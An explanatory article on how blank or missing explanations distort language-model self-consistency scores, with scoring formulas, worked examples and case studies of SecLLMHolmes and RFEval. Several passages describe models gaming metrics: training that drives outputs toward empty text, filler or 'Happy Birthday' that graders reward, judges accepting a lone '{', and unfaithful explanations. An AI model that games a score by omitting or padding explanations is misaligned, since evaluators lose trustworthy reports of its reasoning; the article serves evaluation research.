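# Self-consistency scores when a language model leaves out its explanations

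## What consistency scores measure and what counts as a missing explanation

A consistency score measures how well a language model's outputs fit together. Evaluators compare the outputs with each other rather than with an answer key, so a model can score well whether or not its answers are right. This property is usually called self-consistency, a term that covers at least two measurements. One is whether a model repeats its answer when asked the same question again, and the other is whether the reasons it gives support its answer. Models often answer without giving reasons, which greatly affects the second measurement but not the first.

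Suppose a multiple-choice question asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20. Option B is 2 hours 30 minutes and option C is 2 hours 50 minutes. An evaluator puts the question to a model twice and asks for reasons both times. The first output reads "14:50 to 16:50 is two hours, and 16:50 to 17:20 is thirty minutes, so B." The second output is only the letter B. The model gave the same answer both times, and the reasons in the first output support that answer. The second output has no reasons to compare with its answer, so whether it counts as consistent with its explanation depends on the scoring rule.

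### Answer agreement

Answer agreement is how often a model gives the same final answer when an evaluator asks the same question repeatedly. The evaluator samples several outputs with some randomness, extracts the final answer from each and counts the matches.

There is more than one way to count. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 medical exam questions to six models, ten times each, and took the fraction of runs that gave the same answer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which has models turn engineering requirements into logical formulas, counts agreeing pairs of runs instead. If n is the number of runs and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the groups of equivalent outputs, then

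agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

If four out of five runs answer B and one answers C, the most common answer has a share of 80%, but the pair formula gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 60%. Both scores are valid for the same five outputs, so it helps to check which formula was used before comparing two published scores.

Some evaluators also vary the wording of the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's answers across paraphrases of one question and reports that overall accuracy can stay stable while answers to individual questions change between right and wrong.

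"Self-consistency" is best known as the name of a method for raising accuracy, rather than a score. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before its answer (chain-of-thought prompting), sampled 40 such outputs per question and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method counts only the final answers and ignores the reasoning paths, which Wang and colleagues call "optional", a means of reaching the answer. In one of their examples, the model compares the populations of two cities called Albany, gets the figures slightly wrong and still reaches the right answer, and that output counts as much as any other.

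This matters when an evaluator uses the count of matching answers to grade a model, because a model that returns only letters can reach 100% answer agreement. It is not a flaw when the count is used only to pick an answer.

### Answer-explanation consistency

Answer-explanation consistency is how often a model's explanation supports the answer it gave. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a training method for models that handle both images and text, instructs the judge to decide whether the answer follows from the reasoning and forbids it to check the facts. Reasoning that concludes 1+1 equals 3 passes as long as the answer is 3. On the train item, a model is consistent but wrong if it argues "14:50 to 17:50 is three hours, minus ten minutes, so C", and inconsistent if it correctly works out 2 hours 30 minutes but then answers C.

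*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark of 7,186 items, defines a stricter version called stance consistency. An evaluator model labels the position taken in each part of an output (the reasoning, any further explanation, and the final answer), such as the option it favors. The output passes if each part either keeps the position of the part before it or identifies a specific flaw in that earlier part that justifies the change. The labels are fairly dependable, since 95.2% of them matched those of human annotators (a micro-F1 of 0.952).

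These measures are undefined when there is no explanation, so the evaluator has to drop the item, fail it or pass it. Published rules differ even on the related case of reasoning that breaks off. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), which concerns models that reason about audio, uses a judge prompt that counts an output as inconsistent if its reasoning contradicts the answer or is visibly incomplete. Han and colleagues exclude truncated outputs, along with those that have no reasoning or no answer. Reasoning that stops mid-sentence therefore lowers the score under the first rule but is not counted under the second. The *SAIL-RL* instructions also fail any answer that brings in numbers or logic absent from the reasoning. Read literally, that would fail every answer with blank reasoning, though a judge model might not apply it so literally.

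### Changing the input or the reasons

A third family of tests edits something and watches whether the model's behavior changes as its explanation implies. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, edit either the question or the model's written reasoning. In one case a model has reasoned about wearing sandals in snow, and the step that calls snow cold now calls it warm. They rate each edit from 0 (no real change to the argument) to 3 (the argument now clearly favors another option) and compute a flip rate at each strength:

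flip rate = edits of that strength after which the answer changed / all edits of that strength

A model whose behavior fits its stated reasons should flip often at strength 3 and rarely at strength 0.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compares several older self-consistency tests. One inserts words into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions them. A blank explanation can't mention them, so if the rule is applied literally, it fails whenever the answer changes.

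### Outputs with no usable explanation

For scoring purposes, an explanation is text in the output that gives reasons for the answer, whether in the response itself or in a separate reasoning block. An output can lack an explanation for several unrelated reasons, and a scoring program that records every case as "blank" loses the information about why the explanation is missing.

| Output type | Definition | Example on the train item |
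|---|---|---|
| Explained answer | An answer with reasons for it | "14:50 to 16:50 is two hours, plus thirty minutes, so B." |
| Missing explanation | An answer with no reasons, although the evaluator asked for them or the score needs them | "B" |
| Abstention | A statement by the model that it does not know or that the question has no answer | "I can't tell, because the two stations may be in different time zones." |
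| Refusal | An output that declines the task on grounds of policy or role, not of knowledge | "I can only help with questions about your bank account." |
| Empty output | A completed call that returns no usable text | A response of zero characters |
| Parse failure | An answer or explanation that exists but that the scoring program did not extract | "It takes two and a half hours," when the program looks for a letter |

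Missing explanations are normal in current models. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, the model may answer a simple factual question directly, without a reasoning block, and no effort setting guarantees a block on every request. A model can also reason without showing its reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, another page of the same documentation, states that recent Claude models return reasoning blocks with an empty text field by default, and that developers who request the text get only a summary. An evaluator who scores the empty blocks could record an explanation as missing even though the model reasoned at length.

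Abstention and refusal are easy to confuse because both leave the question unanswered. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, counts both phrases such as "I don't know" and replies that point out a problem with the question as abstention. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reserves "refusal" for responses that decline a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses "refusal" for both, and what it calls "knowledge-based refusal" is an abstention in the terms of the table. An abstention can include good reasons, as the time-zone example does. A request for reasons can also provoke a refusal. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse a prompt that tries to draw their internal reasoning into the response text.

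A call that returns an empty output has still succeeded, although it looks like a technical fault. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes responses that end normally after two or three tokens (the units of text a model produces) with no content. In a timeout or a crash, the call never completes. Not every study separates these cases. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on math problems, groups timeouts, crashes and missing output as "hard failure". It uses a separate category, "extraction failure", for output in which the program can find no usable final answer.

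Parse failures can dominate a count of missing answers or explanations. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching script failed to find the answer in models' outputs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the script failed on 97.6% of outputs from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and 0.0% of outputs from the 9-billion-parameter version. Counting unparsed outputs as unanswered questions would suggest that the smaller model almost never answers. Explanations can be miscounted in the same way, for example when a script looks for reasons before the answer and the model puts them after it.

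### Numerator and denominator

Every score here is a fraction, and most disputes over missing explanations are about what belongs on the bottom of it. Let N be the number of items the evaluator attempted, E the number with an explanation, and C the number whose explanation supports the answer. Then:

- explanation rate = E / N
- conditional consistency = C / E
- explained-and-consistent rate = C / N
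- missingness bounds = from C / N, if every missing explanation had been inconsistent, to (C + N − E) / N, if every one had been consistent

The explained-and-consistent rate is the product of the two rates above it, so it falls further below conditional consistency as more explanations go missing. If the evaluator samples each item several times, the same fractions count outputs instead of items. Answer agreement has a different denominator, the number of runs or pairs of runs, and its calculation does not use E.

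Papers that report accuracy differ in how they count invalid outputs. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models to judge responsibility and blame, and computed accuracy over valid predictions only. They also measured how well each model ranked the people in a scenario, and excluded the whole scenario if any prediction in it was invalid. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* instead keeps extraction failures and hard failures in the denominator as wrong answers.

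### Consistency, correctness and faithfulness

People treat consistency as a sign of quality for two fairly good reasons. First, it needs no answer key, so it is easy to measure and can be used on questions where nobody has the answer. The second reason is practical, and Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) present it in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* before testing it. If two models do equally well on benchmarks, the more consistent one looks like the safer choice for software in which a model reviews its own work, because it should drift less between drafting and checking. In their test, a model produces something to a specification, and the same model is then asked whether the result meets that specification.

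The other reason is that Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Their result concerns agreement among answers, so it doesn't show that answer-explanation consistency also correlates with accuracy. The two are different quantities, though they often go by the same name.

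Correctness is whether the answer is right, and checking it requires an answer key or an expert. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the prompt for the train item contains six solved examples, all with the answer B, and the model picks B because of that pattern but then writes out arithmetic that supports it. The explanation is unfaithful, even though the answer is correct and other runs may well repeat it. If the model writes only "B", there is no explanation to assess for faithfulness, though the letter can still be correct and agree with other runs.

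Parcalabescu and Frank argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the processes inside a model that produce an answer may differ from those that produce its explanation, and tests that compare only outputs cannot detect this. Le and colleagues accept the point and claim only to measure self-consistency. Han and colleagues call their combined score "faithfulness" but present it as a behavioral stand-in. The score requires stance consistency and also that inserting flawed reasoning changes the model's reasoning or answer. By Parcalabescu and Frank's argument, it is still a consistency test, and that seems the safer label. The distinction is substantive, because when Bolla and colleagues separately measured accuracy, answer agreement and the influence of the cited reasons on the same medical questions, the three measures diverged.

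## How missing explanations change a consistency score

When an evaluator measures whether a model's answers match its explanations, items with no explanation can be left out of the score, counted as consistent, or counted as inconsistent. This choice can change one model's score by 80 percentage points and reverse the ranking of two models. In some tests nobody makes the choice deliberately, and it depends on how the formula handles a missing explanation.

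### Three scoring rules

Suppose a model attempts N items, leaves out the explanation for m of them, and gives an explanation that supports its answer for k of them. In the earlier notation, E = N − m and C = k. A drop rule excludes the unexplained items, so the score is k / (N − m), which is the conditional consistency. A pass rule counts them as consistent, so the score is (k + m) / N. A fail rule keeps them in the total but does not count them as consistent, so the score is k / N, which is the explained-and-consistent rate.

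Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions. Model A leaves out 10 explanations, and 171 of the 190 it writes support its answers. Model B leaves out 160, and 38 of the 40 it writes support its answers.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | k / (N − m) | 171 / 190 = 90.0% | 38 / 40 = 95.0% |
| Pass | (k + m) / N | 181 / 200 = 90.5% | 198 / 200 = 99.0% |
| Fail | k / N | 171 / 200 = 85.5% | 38 / 200 = 19.0% |

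Model B scores 5 points higher than the other model under the drop rule and 8.5 points higher under the pass rule, but 66.5 points lower under the fail rule. Its lead under the drop rule is based on only 40 explanations, and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 5-point gap.

The pass rule amounts to counting inconsistent explanations and subtracting their share from 100%. Model A has 19 of them and Model B has 2. Part of that difference arises because B's explanations are more consistent: 5% fail to support the answer, compared with 10% of A's. Most of it arises because B wrote only about a fifth as many explanations.

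The score also depends on which explanations are missing. If Model A had also left out its 19 inconsistent explanations, its score would rise to 100% under both the drop rule and the pass rule, and stay at 85.5% under the fail rule. If it had left out 19 consistent ones instead, it would score 88.9% under the drop rule, an unchanged 90.5% under the pass rule, and 76.0% under the fail rule. Leaving out an explanation therefore never lowers a pass-rule score and never raises a fail-rule score. It can raise or lower a drop-rule score, which is a problem if a model tends to explain the easier items.

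### Missingness bounds

The fail and pass scores are also the missingness bounds, because they assume that none or all of the missing explanations would have supported the answer. The full score, which the evaluator would get with every explanation in hand, must lie between them. For Model A they run from 85.5% to 90.5%, and for Model B from 19% to 99%. The distance between them is m / N, the share of items without an explanation. (This treats the answers as fixed, although a model made to explain itself might also answer differently.)

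Economists use the same reasoning for surveys and policy studies with missing outcomes, and call it partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes such worst-case bounds as free of assumptions, the widest range of values that the observed data allow. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. Missing outcomes are an identification problem. More data of the same kind bring more missing outcomes along with the new observations, so the bounds do not narrow. If an evaluator gave Model B 20,000 questions and it still explained a fifth of them, the standard error on its 95% score would become very small, but the bounds would still be about 80 points apart.

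Conditional consistency always falls within the bounds. It equals the full score only if the missing explanations would have been consistent at the same rate as the written ones. For Model A, treating the two as equal assumes that 9 of the 10 missing explanations would have supported the answer, and even a badly wrong guess would move the score by a few points at most. For Model B, it assumes that 152 of the 160 missing explanations would have supported the answer, based on the 40 that were written.

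Model A's range lies entirely inside Model B's, so the bounds alone cannot determine which model is more consistent. If none of A's 10 missing explanations would have been consistent, B scores higher only if at least 134 of its 160 missing explanations (84%) would have been. If all 10 of A's would have been consistent, B needs at least 144 (90%). Whether that is plausible depends on why B leaves explanations out.

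The range of 19% to 99% is wide because the evaluator knows almost nothing about how consistent Model B is, and reporting only "95%" would hide that. People usually complain that worst-case bounds like these are too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used them for surveys with missing data in 1953 and then abandoned them because the results were often very conservative.

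Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients' test results are missing, and they often check whether their conclusion holds under several ways of treating the missing results. *Does HAART Efficacy Translate to Effectiveness?*, a study of combination drug therapy for HIV, compared patients treated in clinical trials with patients treated outside them. Results were unavailable for 242 patients (33%), including 36.4% of the non-trial patients and 24.6% of the trial patients. The researchers reran the comparison assuming different success rates for these patients, including a version that counted every missing result as a failure. For the earlier period, all but one of these analyses significantly favored trial participation. For the later period, only one of nine did, and it was an extreme case. Unlike the comparison between Models A and B, the early finding hardly depended on how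 the missing results were treated.

### Other routes to a high score

Some tests pass items with missing explanations even though nobody chose that rule. If a judge only flags contradictions between the explanation and the answer, an item with an empty explanation passes because there is nothing to flag. Very short explanations are also more likely to pass because they contain fewer statements that could contradict the answer.

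Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this effect with factual errors in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke a policy, at first rewarding them based on the final label. The explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became semantically empty. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement to the shorter outputs, which had fewer factual statements to get wrong. The models' grasp of the policy had not improved. A count of contradictions, which they did not measure, can also fall simply because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that could conflict.

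Even a judge that is supposed to look for positive evidence may pass a nearly blank text. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that some judge models accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to a math problem.

A model can also gain by writing fewer parts. Suppose a test requires every part of an output to agree with the part before it. An output with reasoning and an answer has one link to check. If the model adds a separate explanation between them, there are two. If each link holds 95% of the time and the links are independent, then

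- one link passes 95% of the time
- two links pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time
- ten links pass 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the links being independent. The two-link pass rate is 90% if the links never break in the same output, and it approaches 95% if they tend to break together. It can't exceed 95%, because every output that passes both checks also passes each one. But the comparison assumes that the remaining link holds as often once the middle part is gone, and that needs checking.

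This can happen in published tests, including RFEval, whose definition drops an absent explanation from the chain. A similar asymmetry appears in methods that grade reasoning one step at a time. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) judges each step together with everything before it, so adding steps can make a correct chain incorrect but can never repair an incorrect one. Evaluators who count missing explanations can also easily overlook the gain from a shorter chain. An output that has reasoning but no separate explanation still gives reasons, so they may not include it in m.

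Missing explanations can also change a score based on similarity. An evaluator might ask the same question several times and measure how alike the explanations are, rather than comparing each explanation with its answer. Two empty texts are identical, so an exact-match comparison gives them the highest possible score. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in either text. For two blanks this is 0 / 0, so the programmer has to choose what value to return. If the program returns 1, blanks again count as perfect agreement.

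Five runs give ten pairs to compare. If a model writes five explanations with an average similarity of 0.6, its score is 0.6. A model that writes one explanation and leaves four blank gets the same score, because six of its pairs consist of two blanks and score 1, while the other four pair a blank with a text and score 0. A model that leaves all five blank scores 1.

Answer agreement ignores explanations, so the same answers get the same score with or without them. *GLaPE* (2024) starts from this measure to choose between prompts without an answer key, and in one of its examples a prompt leads to a wrong answer with 70% agreement. Free-text explanations would be hard to include in the score because, as *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) points out, a majority vote works only when a problem has a unique, closed-form answer, such as a number.

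### When missing explanations lower the score

The fail rule has the opposite problem. Of Model B's 162 failures, 160 have no explanation and only 2 have one that doesn't support the answer, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from its 19% score that it contradicts itself in four outputs out of five. The score correctly measures how often a user gets an answer with supporting reasons, but it is far too low as a measure of how well the model's reasons fit its answers.

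Some tests have this bias built in because they require the explanation to contain something specific. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, examined one such test on 62 models. It is the word-insertion test described earlier, known as the counterfactual test:

counterfactual score = changed answers whose explanation mentions the word / all changed answers

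If a model leaves half of its explanations blank at random and mentions the word in 60% of the rest, its score is 30%. A model can score 100% by always repeating the entire question as its explanation, because the question contains the word, but this does not show which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues therefore also measure the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model scores well only if it mentions words that changed the answer more often than words that didn't. Repeating the question no longer raises the score. Leaving every explanation blank doesn't either, because mentions then don't vary and the correlation is undefined. An evaluator still has to notice this, because a program that replaces undefined values with zero would give a model with no explanations the same score as one whose explanations carry no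 information.

Explanation length affects these scores even when no explanations are missing. On two of the three datasets, the human-written examples were shorter than the explanations that instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions) wrote on their own. Models that imitated those examples mentioned inserted words less often, whether or not the word had changed the answer. On the third dataset, the examples were longer, and models mentioned inserted words more often in both cases. An apparent difference in faithfulness between two kinds of model may therefore be partly due to how much they write.

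### Training and prompt selection

These biases could do more damage when someone uses the score to choose or train a model. Suppose A and B are instead the same model under two prompts, and a program keeps the prompt with the higher score. Under the drop rule or the pass rule, the program would keep the prompt that makes the model leave out 80% of its explanations. This is an inference from the formulas, not a reported result.

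Say the model's explanation for an item would support its answer with probability p. Under the pass rule, explaining the item scores p on average and leaving it blank scores 1, so a blank is always at least as good. Under the drop rule, a blank raises the overall score whenever p is below the model's current average, which would favor skipping the items the model finds hardest to explain. Under the fail rule, a blank scores 0, so explaining is never worse. A training method that rewarded one of these scores would presumably push the model toward whichever choice raises that score.

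Training on answer agreement has a known failure of this kind, though it concerns answers and not explanations. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proof that if the reward goes to whichever answer is most common among a model's samples, training drives the model toward always giving the answer it already favored, right or wrong. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained models to answer the same way across different wordings of a task, and noted that a model could reach maximal consistency by giving one label to every question. To stop training before that happened, they used Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

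kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two wordings each produce the answer B on a random 95% of questions and A on the rest, they agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa can therefore detect a model that repeats one label, but it would not detect missing explanations because it uses only the labels.

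*Stop Summation* (2025) shows that training can produce empty outputs when the reward comes from a model that grades reasoning steps. Some math models trained this way ended up writing "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The grading model gave these responses high scores because it reads from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. Supplying correct answers for about a tenth of the training problems made training much more stable. The grader was meant to assess whether steps were correct, so the result applies to consistency rewards only by analogy.

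The closest case is *CLARity* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which did train on answer-explanation consistency, using multiple-choice exams in law and medicine. In a pilot on the law questions, rewarding only correct answers had raised the share of inconsistent responses from 7% to 31%. *CLARity* added a penalty for responses whose reasoning endorses different options from the final answer. The same penalty applies if the judge finds no clear verdict on the options, so a blank explanation counts as a failure.

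Even with that penalty, the models tended to write less. When Lin and colleagues skipped their usual first stage, a short period of training that rewards going through the options one at a time, responses became much shorter and more superficial, apparently because simple reasoning was less likely to be penalized. A weak judge also encouraged simpler outputs. Measured against a much larger model, a judge with 7 billion parameters caught 94% of inconsistencies, while one with 1.5 billion caught 40%. The full method, which used the first stage and the 7-billion-parameter judge and also reworked the easier training questions, reached 94.1% consistency on the law questions, compared with 69.3% under standard training. If models write less even when missing explanations are penalized, a reward that left out blank explanations or counted them as consistent would probably lead them to write even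 less.

A model can also avoid a penalty for blank explanations by writing filler, such as one vague sentence that agrees with its answer. To counter the collapse in their moderation models, Liu and colleagues added a reward for explanations within a target length range and another for reasoning that applied the policy correctly. For one 7-billion-parameter model, F1 (which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct) rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 with both, although the confidence intervals overlap.

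## Two benchmarks in which missing reasoning mattered

Two published benchmarks show the same problem in real results. SecLLMHolmes, from 2023, tests whether language models can find security flaws in code. Its consistency test ignored reasons, so leaving them out did not lower a model's score. In RFEval, the 2026 benchmark that introduced stance consistency, missing reasoning lowered one model's score on one task to 3%.

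### SecLLMHolmes

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models by asking them whether a program had a particular security flaw. The benchmark has 17 prompts and 228 code scenarios: 48 handwritten programs, 30 from real software projects, and 150 variants with changes such as renamed functions. Half of the handwritten programs have a flaw, and the other half are patched versions of those. The models include GPT-4 and two models built on Google's PaLM2, chat-bison and codechat-bison. All eight are long out of date, so the results are useful here for showing how the scoring worked but are weak evidence about current models.

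GPT-4 also did the extraction, reading each output and recording a verdict (yes, no or no definite answer) and a summary of the reason, or "n/a" if the output gave none. The published counts therefore include missing explanations.

Before the main experiment, Ullah and colleagues tested whether models repeat their verdicts. They used four programs, a flawed and a patched one for each of two kinds of flaw, and ran each program ten times with each of six prompts, for 24 tests per model. A model passed a test if all ten verdicts were the same, whether or not they were right. With the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 0, codechat-bison passed all 24. GPT-4 failed five of the 12 tests on the out-of-bounds write, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

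Only 14 of codechat-bison's 24 repeated verdicts were correct. On the out-of-bounds write, its verdicts were perfectly repeatable but depended only on the prompt. Three of the prompts led it to call both the flawed program and the patched one vulnerable, and the other three led it to call both safe.

Ullah and colleagues counted reasons in a much larger set of outputs, 816 per model, from running all 17 prompts on all 48 handwritten programs. The PaLM2 models left many decisions unexplained, while GPT-4 gave a reason for every answer. GPT-4 was also the most accurate, getting 43 of the 48 programs right on its best prompts.

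Their counts also give a rough measure of answer-explanation consistency. They sorted explained answers by whether the verdict was right and whether the reason was right. In the table below, an answer is "aligned" if both were right or both were wrong. The measure is rough because a wrong reason doesn't necessarily support a wrong verdict.

| Model | Passed all 24 repeat tests | Explained / answered | Aligned, as a share of explained answers | Aligned, as a share of all answers |
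|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 810 / 810 (100%) | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Code Llama 34B | Yes | 814 / 814 (100%) | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 788 / 800 (98.5%) | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| codechat-bison | Yes | 680 / 719 (94.6%) | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| chat-bison | No | 724 / 782 (92.6%) | 93.4% | 86.4% |

When only explained answers count, both PaLM2 models score higher than Code Llama and GPT-3.5, but by less than two points, which could easily be chance. When missing explanations count as failures, both PaLM2 models score lower than the other two. Only 5% to 7% of the PaLM2 models' answers lacked an explanation, but that was enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores.

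Code Llama passed every repeat test and explained every answer, so a model can repeat its verdicts while explaining them.

The repeat test and the count of reasons come from different outputs, so they don't show how many of codechat-bison's repeated verdicts had reasons. Ullah and colleagues measured both on the same runs in another experiment, which varied the temperature on harder programs, again with ten runs each, using a prompt that casts the model as a security expert. At a temperature of 0.5, chat-bison called the patched out-of-bounds program safe in all ten runs and never gave a reason. At 0.25, it wrongly called the flawed program safe in all ten runs, again without giving a reason. In both cases, answer agreement was 100% and the explanation rate was zero. The samples are small, but they show that this combination occurs in practice.

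Across all the temperatures, the two PaLM2 models gave no reason for 129 of their 240 verdicts on the out-of-bounds programs. Most likely, they gave reasons when they found a flaw and usually gave none when they called the code safe, since in every group of ten runs the number of reasons equaled the number of "vulnerable" verdicts or exceeded it by one or two. With the same prompt, the same models left out the reason for only 6 of 240 verdicts on programs with a different flaw, SQL injection (in which an attacker slips commands into a database query). An overall explanation rate of 93% or 95% does not show differences of this size.

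### The correct reasoning rate

Ullah and colleagues also measured how often a model's reasons were right, by comparing them with explanations that security experts had written. Their correct reasoning rate covers only correct answers that have a reason:

correct reasoning rate = correct answers with a correct reason / correct answers with any reason

This is a measure of correctness and not of consistency, but it has the same problem with its denominator. One prompt, labeled D2, includes a definition of the flaw. With that prompt, codechat-bison answered all 48 questions and got 24 right. It explained 15 of those 24, and 14 of the explanations were correct. The same 14 explanations give three different rates:

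- 14 / 15 = 93% of the correct answers that had a reason, which is the correct reasoning rate
- 14 / 24 = 58% of all correct answers
- 14 / 48 = 29% of all questions

If the model had given the nine missing reasons and all were right, the second figure would be 23 / 24, or 96%. The published rate is close to that upper limit because it leaves out the nine unexplained answers.

The researchers also used the correct reasoning rate to choose the best prompt for each model. Each prompt's score was the sum of the share of questions the model answered, its accuracy on those questions, and the correct reasoning rate, each weighted by 0.33. This score penalized declining to answer but not answering without a reason. For codechat-bison on D2, the score is 0.33 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.933), or about 0.80. Suppose another prompt also produced 24 correct answers, but with a reason for every one, of which 20 were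 right. Its score would be 0.33 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.833), or 0.77, which is lower than D2's even though it produced six more correct explanations.

That didn't happen here, since the researchers' best prompt for codechat-bison had step-by-step instructions, and the model got 31 of 48 answers right with it. Including the share of answers with a reason, or dividing by all correct answers, would have removed the risk.

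### Scoring verdicts and reasons together

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. In one run, codechat-bison correctly flagged an out-of-bounds write but wrongly said that the code never checks the length of its input. The actual flaw is that the program replaces each ampersand with five characters but reserves space for only four. A developer who relied on that explanation would add a redundant length check and leave the flaw in place.

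Some vulnerability studies from 2026 give credit for a verdict only if the reason is also right. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities and their patched versions. Each model had to give a verdict and fill in a field for the root cause, which GPT-5 compared with a cause that human experts had verified. If a model called flawed code vulnerable but named the wrong cause, the result counted as a miss, the same as calling the code safe. By this standard, 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning. Some of that may be judging error, because human reviewers disagreed with 9% of GPT-5's "mismatch" decisions, compared with 1.5% of its "match" decisions.

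A blank root cause should also count as a miss under this rule, because the judge records a match only when the two causes agree. But the rule does not cover verdicts of "not vulnerable," so a model that correctly calls patched code safe gets full credit whether or not it gives a reason. In SecLLMHolmes, the verdicts that the PaLM2 models left unexplained were apparently "not vulnerable" ones, so this kind of joint scoring would have missed most of those gaps too.

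Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, replace the free-text explanation with a structured record. The model must list the pointers involved, each memory operation and its effect on the state of the memory, and the verdict that follows. An auditing program, which uses a language model only for some checks, then compares these entries with the source code and checks that they support the verdict. This makes omissions within an explanation easier to find. In one example, the audit flagged that a model's record left out two lines that release memory. A judge model had accepted the same model's free-text explanation. Hu and colleagues report that their audit caught 87% of the reasoning errors that a judge model missed when it read free text.

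They also report that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. That looks high next to their own figures for four recent models, where between 19% and 34% of responses made unverifiable claims about code outside the excerpt or about programming conventions. Only Anthropic's Sonnet 5 often cited outside knowledge, such as past bug reports. It did so in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

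### RFEval

RFEval tests twelve open-weight models on seven tasks, including math, code, law and reviewing scientific papers. Han and colleagues first have each model answer an item normally. They then run the item again, having the model continue from a flawed argument placed at the start of its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote these arguments, each of which leads to a specific wrong answer.

A pair of outputs passes if it meets three conditions:

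- The normal output is stance-consistent (it has no unexplained change of position).
- The second output is also stance-consistent, starting from the inserted argument.
- The insertion changed the position of either the reasoning or the answer.

The benchmark scores a pair only if the inserted argument supports a different position from the model's normal reasoning. Otherwise, a lack of change would be hard to interpret.

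Of the scored pairs, 50.3% passed, and pass rates ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. For most models, few failures came from the normal outputs. Qwen3-32B's normal outputs were stance-consistent 99% of the time, and most of its failures appeared only after the insertion.

Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, was an exception. In the paper-review task, which asks whether a scientific paper is acceptable, it scored 3.09%, while the other eleven models scored between 47% and 98%. Han and colleagues found that a large fraction of its normal outputs had an empty reasoning block, which made the first condition almost impossible to meet. Its normal outputs on this task averaged 27 tokens, compared with 300 to 596 for the other models. After the insertion, its outputs averaged 740 tokens, more than any other model's. The low score therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-8B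 was unable to write reasoning about these papers, although a few very long outputs could account for much of that average.

RFEval's rule of excluding outputs without reasoning should have prevented this score, but the program evidently scored the empty outputs anyway.

The evaluator model can label text with no clear position "I don't know," and it probably gave the empty blocks that label. Because "I don't know" differs from every position an inserted argument could take, nearly every empty output would qualify for scoring. The published figures support this explanation, since 96% of Qwen3-8B's paper reviews qualified, compared with 34% to 63% for the other models. Moving from "I don't know" to a definite answer would then count as an unexplained change of position, and the output would fail.

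With a small change, the program could have treated an empty reasoning block as absent, and the normal output would have passed instead. The answer would then have come first, and under the formal definition of stance consistency, the first part of an output passes automatically because nothing comes before it. The same benchmark could therefore have dropped, failed or passed the same blank, depending on how the program represented it.

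The 3.09% score is also a poor measure of the reviews that did have reasoning. It represents about 32 passes out of roughly 1,030 scored pairs, and the published counts don't separate out the pairs with empty reasoning. If none of the empty pairs passed, the pass rate for the rest would be about 6% with 500 empty pairs and about 24% with 900.

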